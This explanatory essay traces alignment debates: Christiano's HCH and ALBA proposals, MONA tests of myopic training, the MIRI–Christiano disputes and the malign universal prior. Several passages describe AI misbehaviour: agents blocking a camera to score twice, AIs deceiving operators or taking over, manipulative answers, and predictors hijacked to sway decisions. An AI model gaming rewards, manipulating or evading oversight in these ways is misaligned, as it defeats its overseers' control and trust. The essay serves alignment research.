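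One forum contributor wanted to use HCH to define manipulation. An AI's action would count as non-manipulative if it changed HCH's answers no more than telling Hugh some piece of information would. A critic replied that an action might barely change the answers to the chosen questions yet greatly change what happened when people acted on those answers. Another question was why an AI that could reason about HCH shouldn't just ask it what to do. The contributor hoped that checking for manipulation would be easier than working out HCH's answers, but had no strong argument for this.

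### ALBA

Using 1,111 copies of Hugh is impossible, so Christiano proposed replacing them with trained AI systems, a few at a time. He published this proposal, called ALBA, on the blog in 2016.

Hugh trains a system to choose the actions he would immediately rate highest. The system is no wiser than he is, but it is much faster. He then uses many copies of it to help him judge harder questions. This way of strengthening the overseer, Hugh, is called amplification. With the copies' help, he trains a second system, then uses copies of that one to help him train a third, and so on.

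The rounds build up the tree from the bottom. If the first system answers as Hugh would alone, Hugh with ten copies of it does the work of 11 people. If the second system learns to match that group, Hugh with ten copies of the second does the work of 111. After one more round, he does the work of 1,111 people with only ten assistants running.

Each training round has to produce a system that tries to do what its overseers want, even in situations that never came up in training, and that keeps most of their ability. Amplification then has to make the group more capable than its members without the group as a whole pursuing something that none of them would approve of. As a rough illustration, if amplification improves decisions by 50% and training loses 20% of the result, each round is a net gain of 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If training loses 40%, each round makes the system worse (1.5 × 0.6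 = 0.9).

Oversight also takes a lot of time. Suppose the assistant makes one decision a second and Hugh, with his helpers, needs eight hours to review one properly. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so reviewing every decision would take 28,800 reviewers per assistant, all working without a break. If Hugh reviews only one decision in 28,800, he needs an average of one second of review for each second of the assistant's work.

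He has to pick the decisions at random, and the assistant must not be able to tell which ones he will pick. Even then he will be slow to find rare failures. If one decision in a thousand is harmful, he will need about a thousand reviews on average to find the first. By then the assistant will have made 28.8 million decisions, about 28,800 of them harmful. ALBA therefore also needed red teams, which search for situations where the system behaves badly, and informed oversight, which gives the overseer enough information about how the system reached a decision to judge that decision.

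### Responses on the forum

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought ALBA was good in practice but had a conceptual flaw. In his forum post *ALBA*, he imagines a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. Each agent faithfully passes this reward to a stronger successor. Eventually one agent is strong enough to take over, and its predecessors agree that it should, because they all share the same objective. It then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances where the reward no longer matches what people want. No agent's goal has changed, so Armstrong concluded that it makes little sense to call an agent aligned without saying how capable it is.

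Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant an agent trying its best to do what we want. An agent isn't doing its best if it gives its successor a reward that people can see would be against their interests to maximise. The agent might still fail because it lacked some ability or generalised badly, but he saw those as separate problems to take one at a time. He added that he could try his best to help someone, even an alien, without knowing what they really wanted.

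This answers Armstrong's example as he states it, but a commenter described a harder one. People might not notice that a reward was bad until they felt its effects, and by then those effects might have changed what they valued. Christiano's reply relies on each agent foreseeing such effects better than people do, an ability that amplification is supposed to supply.

Jessica Taylor's forum post *ALBA requires incremental design of good long term memory systems* examines a possible weak point in the scheme, the choice of what a system should store between episodes (the separate stretches of work that its overseers score). The system can keep all its photographs but not the results of every possible computation, so the overseers have to judge which results will be useful later. They can start with weak systems and use those to help judge stronger ones. Taylor still called this one of the "most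 magic" parts of ALBA and said most of the alignment problem might be hidden there. A reply to the post proposed copying whatever memory mechanism the competing unaligned AI used and changing it to make it safe.

She also warned against treating several questions as one long episode. If one answer can affect which question comes next, the system has an incentive to give manipulative answers that lead to easier questions. Fixing the questions in advance removes that incentive.

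In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a 2017 forum post, Taylor praised Christiano for offering a strategy, whereas agent foundations offered a list of questions about strategy. She found it plausible that amplification, informed oversight and red teams would work, but objected that nobody had a model of human reasoning under which HCH would succeed, or a way to show that people fit such a model. She also noted that ALBA trains systems that learn from feedback, whereas people think questions through by deliberating, and feedback doesn't fully explain how people do philosophy.

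Christiano mostly accepted her description of his position but disagreed about the prospects for theory. He thought researchers could analyse all three parts without a full account of how limited minds reason. He didn't expect a formal proof for amplification, but wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

Another commenter asked what such evidence could look like. One could try to understand what good reasoning is and show that the AI does it, or show that the AI reaches much the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions. The commenter saw little hope of doing either in time, especially if the system contained a model trained to imitate a person and nobody understood that model.

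Christiano wanted to show only that an aligned AI would be competent and would help people stay in control while they worked out their values in their own way. He compared this to using a toaster. A buyer can watch an engineer build it and check that it makes toast without a theory of how engineers think. The comparison assumes that the engineer is less capable than the buyer in every respect, so ALBA would need overseers who remained more capable than the systems they trained. The commenter also objected that an AI unable to work out a person's considered values was incompetent in at least one respect, and probably in others.

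Yudkowsky's fullest criticism, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, appeared on LessWrong rather than on the forum. MIRI (2018) also posted it on its blog on 19 May. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another difficulty worse. He could see no single way of filling in the details that would make the whole scheme work.

### Later tests

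In 2018, the year of the *Iterated Amplification* sequence, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried amplification on small algorithmic problems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the method as training a system on a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists it among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no known published test with human judges in which any such oversight scheme beat simply letting people question a modern frontier model. Approval was tested more directly in *MONA* (2025), where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained agents to look only a short way ahead while an overseer who looked further rated each step. An agent trained like this gains nothing from an early step that only sets up a later cheat. They tested language models on two-step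 tasks and other agents in small grid worlds. In one grid world, the agent can block a camera and then score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced cheating there 91.5% of the time, while their method produced none and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time, according to released data that Heath (2026) checked in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Those figures depend on perfect approval. When Heath used a trained model's estimate of approval, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, probably because the training was so short. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that short-sighted training reduces performance somewhat and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval it receives.

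## The 2017 debates on messy AI and malign predictors

In early 2017 Jessica Taylor of MIRI wrote a forum post about why Christiano and MIRI disagreed. It was online by 16 February, when MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) apparently referred to it. The post now has 43 comments.

Taylor asked whether researchers should learn to align messy AI or develop "principled" AI instead. Messy AI might come from brute-force search or gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks through repeated small changes that reduce error. A principled design would follow something like Bayesian probability theory, so its builders would know how it reasoned. In a companion post, Taylor used the Go program AlphaGo to show that one system can have both messy and principled parts. Its builders understood how it searched through moves and how it trained by playing against itself, but not how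 the trained network judged a position.

She used "MIRI" to mean the similar views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein. They could accept messy components in an AI, but only with severely restricted abilities. If Christiano was right that people can align messy AI in general, that restriction is unnecessary.

### Shared worries, different methods

Taylor thought both sides started from the same worries. A very intelligent agent can have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A mind found by random search will probably have values far from ours, and by default it would gather resources and deceive its operators. Most goals that sound useful also go wrong when an agent maximizes them, because the highest-scoring outcome is usually strange, and patching one such failure tends to produce another.

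MIRI's researchers concluded that people should resolve their confusion about reasoning before they build something that reasons. They modeled their approach on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of free will, which looks for the mental process that would make a person feel confused about free will. They thought ordinary AI research tends to hide confusion inside the systems it builds. For example, a neural network might learn to predict which mathematical statements are true, but its builders would still not understand logical uncertainty.

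Taylor's example of the alternative was minimax, a method for playing games. It assumes each player will choose the best move and works backwards from the possible endings. Nobody plays chess like that in full, but a person can follow every step and see why the program chose its move. With a similar account of intelligence in general, builders could say their AI acts for the same reasons as an idealised person doing the same job. Without one, MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine how anyone could justify calling an AI aligned. Soares confirmed these were close to his own main reasons.

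Christiano wanted to alternate between proposing solutions to alignment and looking for reasons why a whole class of solutions must fail, because in his experience of technical research, a problem usually turns out to be either solvable or impossible for a good reason. For example, statisticians can guarantee that a model will do well on new data of the same kind as its training data. They can't guarantee this for clearly different data, because two models may agree on all the training data and still differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

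Christiano first looked for a recipe that would turn any AI technique into an aligned and competitive system, meaning one nearly as efficient as anything else people could build. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent improves some measure of competence, the aligned version should work because gradient descent improves a measure of competence and alignment together. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else, so they need to use whatever technique is already winning. If the recipe proved impossible, a clear obstruction would show which requirement to relax and help persuade AI developers to coordinate. Taylor thought this strategy partly explained why Christiano's work looked so optimistic.

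He also doubted that solving the problem required answering MIRI's questions. An act-based agent might serve its user well without a correct decision theory, since the user may not have one either. MIRI's researchers suspected that "short-term preferences" was too vague and that the old confusions would return once somebody made it precise. Taylor expected to avoid them, but she hadn't built the toy models that would test this.

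She found the reasons on both sides at least somewhat compelling. Her main worry about Christiano's plan was that it needs a recipe that works on every design, while MIRI needs one good design. On the other hand, reasoning may be as messy as biology. Deep learning had already outdone many attempts to write down how people think. It has advanced much further since 2017, which makes it riskier to wait for a principled design.

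Vanessa Kosoy, another contributor, thought the choice between messy and principled AI was a false one. She cared about having a mathematical definition of aligned AI and a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that a given algorithm met it. Taylor agreed that the original question had become unhelpful. She guessed that the real disagreement was whether success would come from aligned versions of generic algorithms or from algorithms that safety researchers made.

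Christiano didn't think a new theory was always necessary. He could imagine a system that was intelligent only to the extent that it imitated an intelligent person, and he saw no particular reason to expect trouble from one. Kosoy replied that such a system would be merely human, and that small errors in the imitation could distort its values. Christiano conceded that nobody yet knew how to build one, let alone make it competitive.

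### Can people work out what they value?

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was more pessimistic than either side on two points. He doubted that people would work out their own values correctly, and he expected aligned AI to cost too much.

Philosophy has few experiments or proofs to correct mistakes, so people's conclusions tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. MIRI's answer had been coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Dai expected that understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to build such an AI would take decades. Christiano's 2012 proposal had at least put the person doing the thinking in a fairly safe simulated environment. In his newer proposals, users might have to judge manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure.

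Taylor tested this worry with a hypothetical AI that puts some people in a secure box with food and housing. The AI gains as much power as it can while keeping the box intact. After 100 years, it asks the people what to do next. They don't need to have solved ethics by then, because they can ask for another century.

Dai replied that rival AIs would try to get a manipulative message into the box. An AI can defend itself by running several copies and checking them against each other, but the people inside can't. Dai also argued that anyone left out would put their resources into other AI projects. Christiano thought much less was needed. The people only had to become wiser without losing their values, and the AI only had to understand what it means for them to control resources, without solving philosophical problems.

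They also argued about bargaining. Dai thought AIs would gain so much by merging that an AI without a sound theory of how to merge would lose out. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful AIs could secure the future together and later flip a coin for control of it. Dai answered that this is unfair to a cautious party. Suppose each side has 50 units of resources, and the flip leaves the winner with 99 and the loser with 1. A side that values every unit equally is no worse off on average. But a side whose utility is the logarithm of its resources would value the flip no more than a guaranteed 10 units or so (the square root of 99 × 1). Christiano thought the cautious side might face such a gamble anyway, because a rival indifferent to risk can keep betting until it has either lost everything or gained enough to win a war.

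Part of this dispute had less to do with MIRI than Dai first assumed. Taylor pointed out that Yudkowsky now preferred a first AI built for limited tasks, and thought Soares did too. Late in the thread, a commenter strongly warned against attempting CEV with the first AI smarter than people. The commenter's strategy was to build the smallest system that could stabilise the world, then use the time gained to decide what to do with the future. Dai said that if MIRI wanted to gain time in this way, he might disagree with it much less.

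### What alignment costs

Dai also doubted that aligned AI could match the efficiency of unaligned AI, which was all Christiano hoped for. An AI that has to serve complicated human values is more complicated than a paperclip maximiser, and its extra parts mean it takes more resources to design, maintain and protect from attack.

Christiano first described the extra work as constant, the same however large the AI project is. When Dai asked him to state this exactly, he said that "constant" was too strong and that he was hoping for sublinear growth, meaning that the extra work grows more slowly than the project. Suppose the extra work is the square root of the original work. A project of 100 person-years then needs another 10, or 10%, and a project of 10,000 needs another 100, or 1%, rather than the 1,000 it would need if the extra work stayed at 10%. The weaker claim doesn't damage his plan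 much, because the extra work still shrinks relative to the project as the project grows.

Another commenter expected a large trade-off between safety and performance. Christiano answered that overheads of 1,000% and 0.1% both seemed quite plausible, and that he hadn't seen strong arguments for linear overhead.

But he had found a case that might defeat his most ambitious goal. Some systems model a person and then search for whatever the model rates highest. For example, a program might model how people judge translations and pick the one with the best score. Christiano said this could well be an insurmountable obstruction. No one in the thread explained why, but a likely reason is Carey's point that a search for the top score tends to find the model's mistakes. The concession matters because this is an ordinary use of machine learning. Christiano had already written, in the blog discussion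 that Dai quoted, that he had become more pessimistic.

Dai also questioned whether obstructions were worth looking for. He argued that an efficient aligned AI almost certainly exists among all possible designs, so nobody could prove that aligned AI must be inefficient. Aligned AI would probably just take longer to build, for many untidy reasons. He added that a recipe for technique A and another for technique B might not work on a system that combined the two techniques. Christiano planned to handle each combination when people seemed likely to use it, and admitted that this plan had little chance of working without new ideas.

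Taylor thought a less tidy result could still be useful. If Dai was right, she expected researchers to find in less than ten years that every aligned version was weaker than the original because it left out some source of power, and to have good reasons to think this would continue indefinitely. Such a result does seem useful for deciding what to study next, but developers who wanted to go ahead could dismiss it more easily than a proof.

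### The factor-of-two estimate

Dai thought AIs would face urgent philosophical problems that nobody could predict or solve in advance. Christiano replied with a rough estimate of how much this should reduce the value of AI control, his term for alignment work.

Let P1 be the probability that people learn to coordinate well enough to restrain dangerous technology before AI arrives that would be catastrophic without AI control. Let P2 be the probability that they learn this before the next hazard, which could be a destructive technology or a serious philosophical mistake. If there is no later hazard, solving AI control raises the chance of a good outcome from P1 to 1, a gain of 1 − P1. If there is one, the chance rises only to P2, a gain of P2 − P1.

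If P1 is 0.2 and P2 is 0.6, later hazards halve the value of AI control, from 0.8 to 0.4. If P2 were only 0.3, they would cut it to 0.1, a factor of eight. Christiano argued that the reduction would be at most a factor of two, which means that people who hadn't learned to coordinate before advanced AI would have at least an even chance of learning to do so before the next hazard.

Dai thought an even chance was very high. He said Christiano had argued on the blog only that AI might help coordination as much as it helped people make destructive technology. Dai also rejected the comparison between philosophical problems and destructive technologies. He argued that nearly every AI, whatever its goals, would want to prevent a technology that could destroy everything, whereas philosophical hurdles burden only aligned AIs, which have to wait while slow humans decide how the AIs may safely merge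 or improve themselves. Unaligned AIs would have no reason to agree to wait and would go ahead without them.

This is a good objection because it lowers P2, the number the estimate depends on most. One commenter answered that an unaligned AI might also have complicated values to work out, so it wouldn't necessarily be faster. That would help only if most unaligned AIs had such values.

The argument over philosophy ended without agreement, and Christiano suggested returning to it once his research was further along. Many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

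### The malign universal prior

Taylor did identify one point of partial agreement. People can reason well about questions they can't check. Astronomers, for example, predict features of distant galaxies that nobody will visit. A brute-force search might find rules of reasoning that work for such questions, but the rules might be part of an agent with its own values. Christiano mostly agreed and favoured an agent-foundations approach to this problem, though not MIRI's existing agenda.

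Taylor's example was the universal prior, which predicts data by considering every program that could have produced it. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, regardless of how long the program takes to run. In a 2016 blog post outside the forum, Christiano had argued that this prior is malign, meaning that some of the programs behind its predictions contain agents working towards bad ends.

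Suppose people use the prior to predict the signal from a camera and base important decisions on the predictions. The intended program contains the laws of physics, which may be short, and long directions for finding that camera in the universe.

The prior also includes programs that simulate other universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants could work out that, because their laws are simple, a signal they leave in an easily described place will have noticeable weight in the prior. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* prompted a story about such a civilisation, whose entire physics fits into a 22-state Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer). If the inhabitants care about other universes, they can look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, predict the camera's signal there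 and write it out. They predict correctly until the decision arrives, then write whatever will sway it in their favour.

The inhabitants' program can compete with the intended one because it doesn't have to specify where the camera is. Suppose specifying that location would take 1,000 bits, and the inhabitants divide their effort equally among 2^500 important places. Picking out the camera then takes them the equivalent of only 500 bits, so their universe and signal could take up to 500 bits more to describe than our physics and still have the greater weight. The inhabitants have also taken into account that somebody is using the prior, a step that participants in the debate call the anthropic update. The intended program doesn't do this.

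*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) tries to quantify this. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, might take only 16 bytes to specify, including a starting pattern that leads to life and a place to read the signal. Xu also guesses that the inhabitants could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Together these would give them an advantage of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. But nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe our physics or locate a camera in it, so the comparison remains open.

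An obvious objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later cheats must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu answers that the program contains only a universe, whose inhabitants decide to cheat for their own reasons, so it needs no instruction to cheat.

### Taylor's repairs

In the forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor (2017) examined several ways to make induction benign. The post was up by 1 June 2017, when another post linked to it. In her example, people use the prior to predict what someone will conclude after a year of thinking in a sealed room. An alien civilisation that controls the prediction can replace those conclusions with a manipulative message.

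A natural repair is to give the predictor the anthropic update too, by designing it to take into account that it is a machine in the world that somebody is using. The aliens can respond by building many similar machines and feeding them the same data. Most machines with that data would then belong to aliens, so the predictor would reasonably conclude that it was probably one of theirs. Ruling out simulations wouldn't help, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor called zoos.

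The predictor could instead weight each possibility by its importance. If there are a million zoo Earths for every natural one, but each has only a billionth of the natural Earth's influence on the universe, the zoos together get a thousandth of its weight. But someone would first have to specify what counts as influence. If the measure wrongly treated some worthless region of space as valuable, the aliens could give their zoos access to it. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the measure right before having a predictor to help.

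Another possibility is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, since simulating a universe is slow. Taylor doubted that this would be enough, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about whether Earth is in a zoo without simulating anything. One commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them, and nobody answered. Christiano suggested that a neural network might be safe if it never used the same parameter in two places. Each step of its computation would then need its own parameter, so extra reasoning would require many more parameters.

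In a longer reply, a commenter argued that an agent with the right goal would weigh importance correctly by itself. But if the agent has to learn that goal by watching a human teacher, the aliens can corrupt its predictions about the teacher. The commenter proposed having the agent learn only the teacher's nearer-term goals, for periods where the honest and malicious hypotheses agree. Taylor thought this was a decent approach if such goals were enough to build on.

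### Later doubts

abramdemski, in *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), lists ten posts on the subject, some of them sceptical. One objection in this later debate is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. Inhabitants of a computable universe therefore can't simulate anyone using it. They could study practical approximations, but these would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates the inhabitants' universe is slow. A defender of the argument replied that an expert can guess how a government will weigh rival advisers without building a copy of the government.

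Others rely on a guarantee that limits the prior's errors. If some 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, the prior's total expected loss exceeds that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however many predictions the prior makes. This limit still allows a lot of harm. Giving the true outcome a probability of only 0.1% adds about 10 bits to the loss, so the prior could make roughly a hundred such mistakes, and a malicious agent can choose when to make them.

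Cole Wyeth, who had worked on limit-computable reflective oracles, partly changed his mind in April 2025. He had thought that if the universal prior gave significant weight to being in a simulation, people should too, so the aliens weren't really attacking it. Other researchers persuaded him that the prior has a flaw the aliens could exploit. It doesn't account for the fact that it is running on a computer, so it gives data from inside a star no less weight than data a computer would receive. The aliens look only for decision-makers, so they need fewer bits to locate a camera.

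Wyeth still doubted that the aliens would have much influence. He argued that moments that are both important and easy to describe must eventually become rare, and that the alien hypothesis loses weight each time one passes without interference. This could take many years, so an attack is still possible. He guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and noted that a real machine would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.
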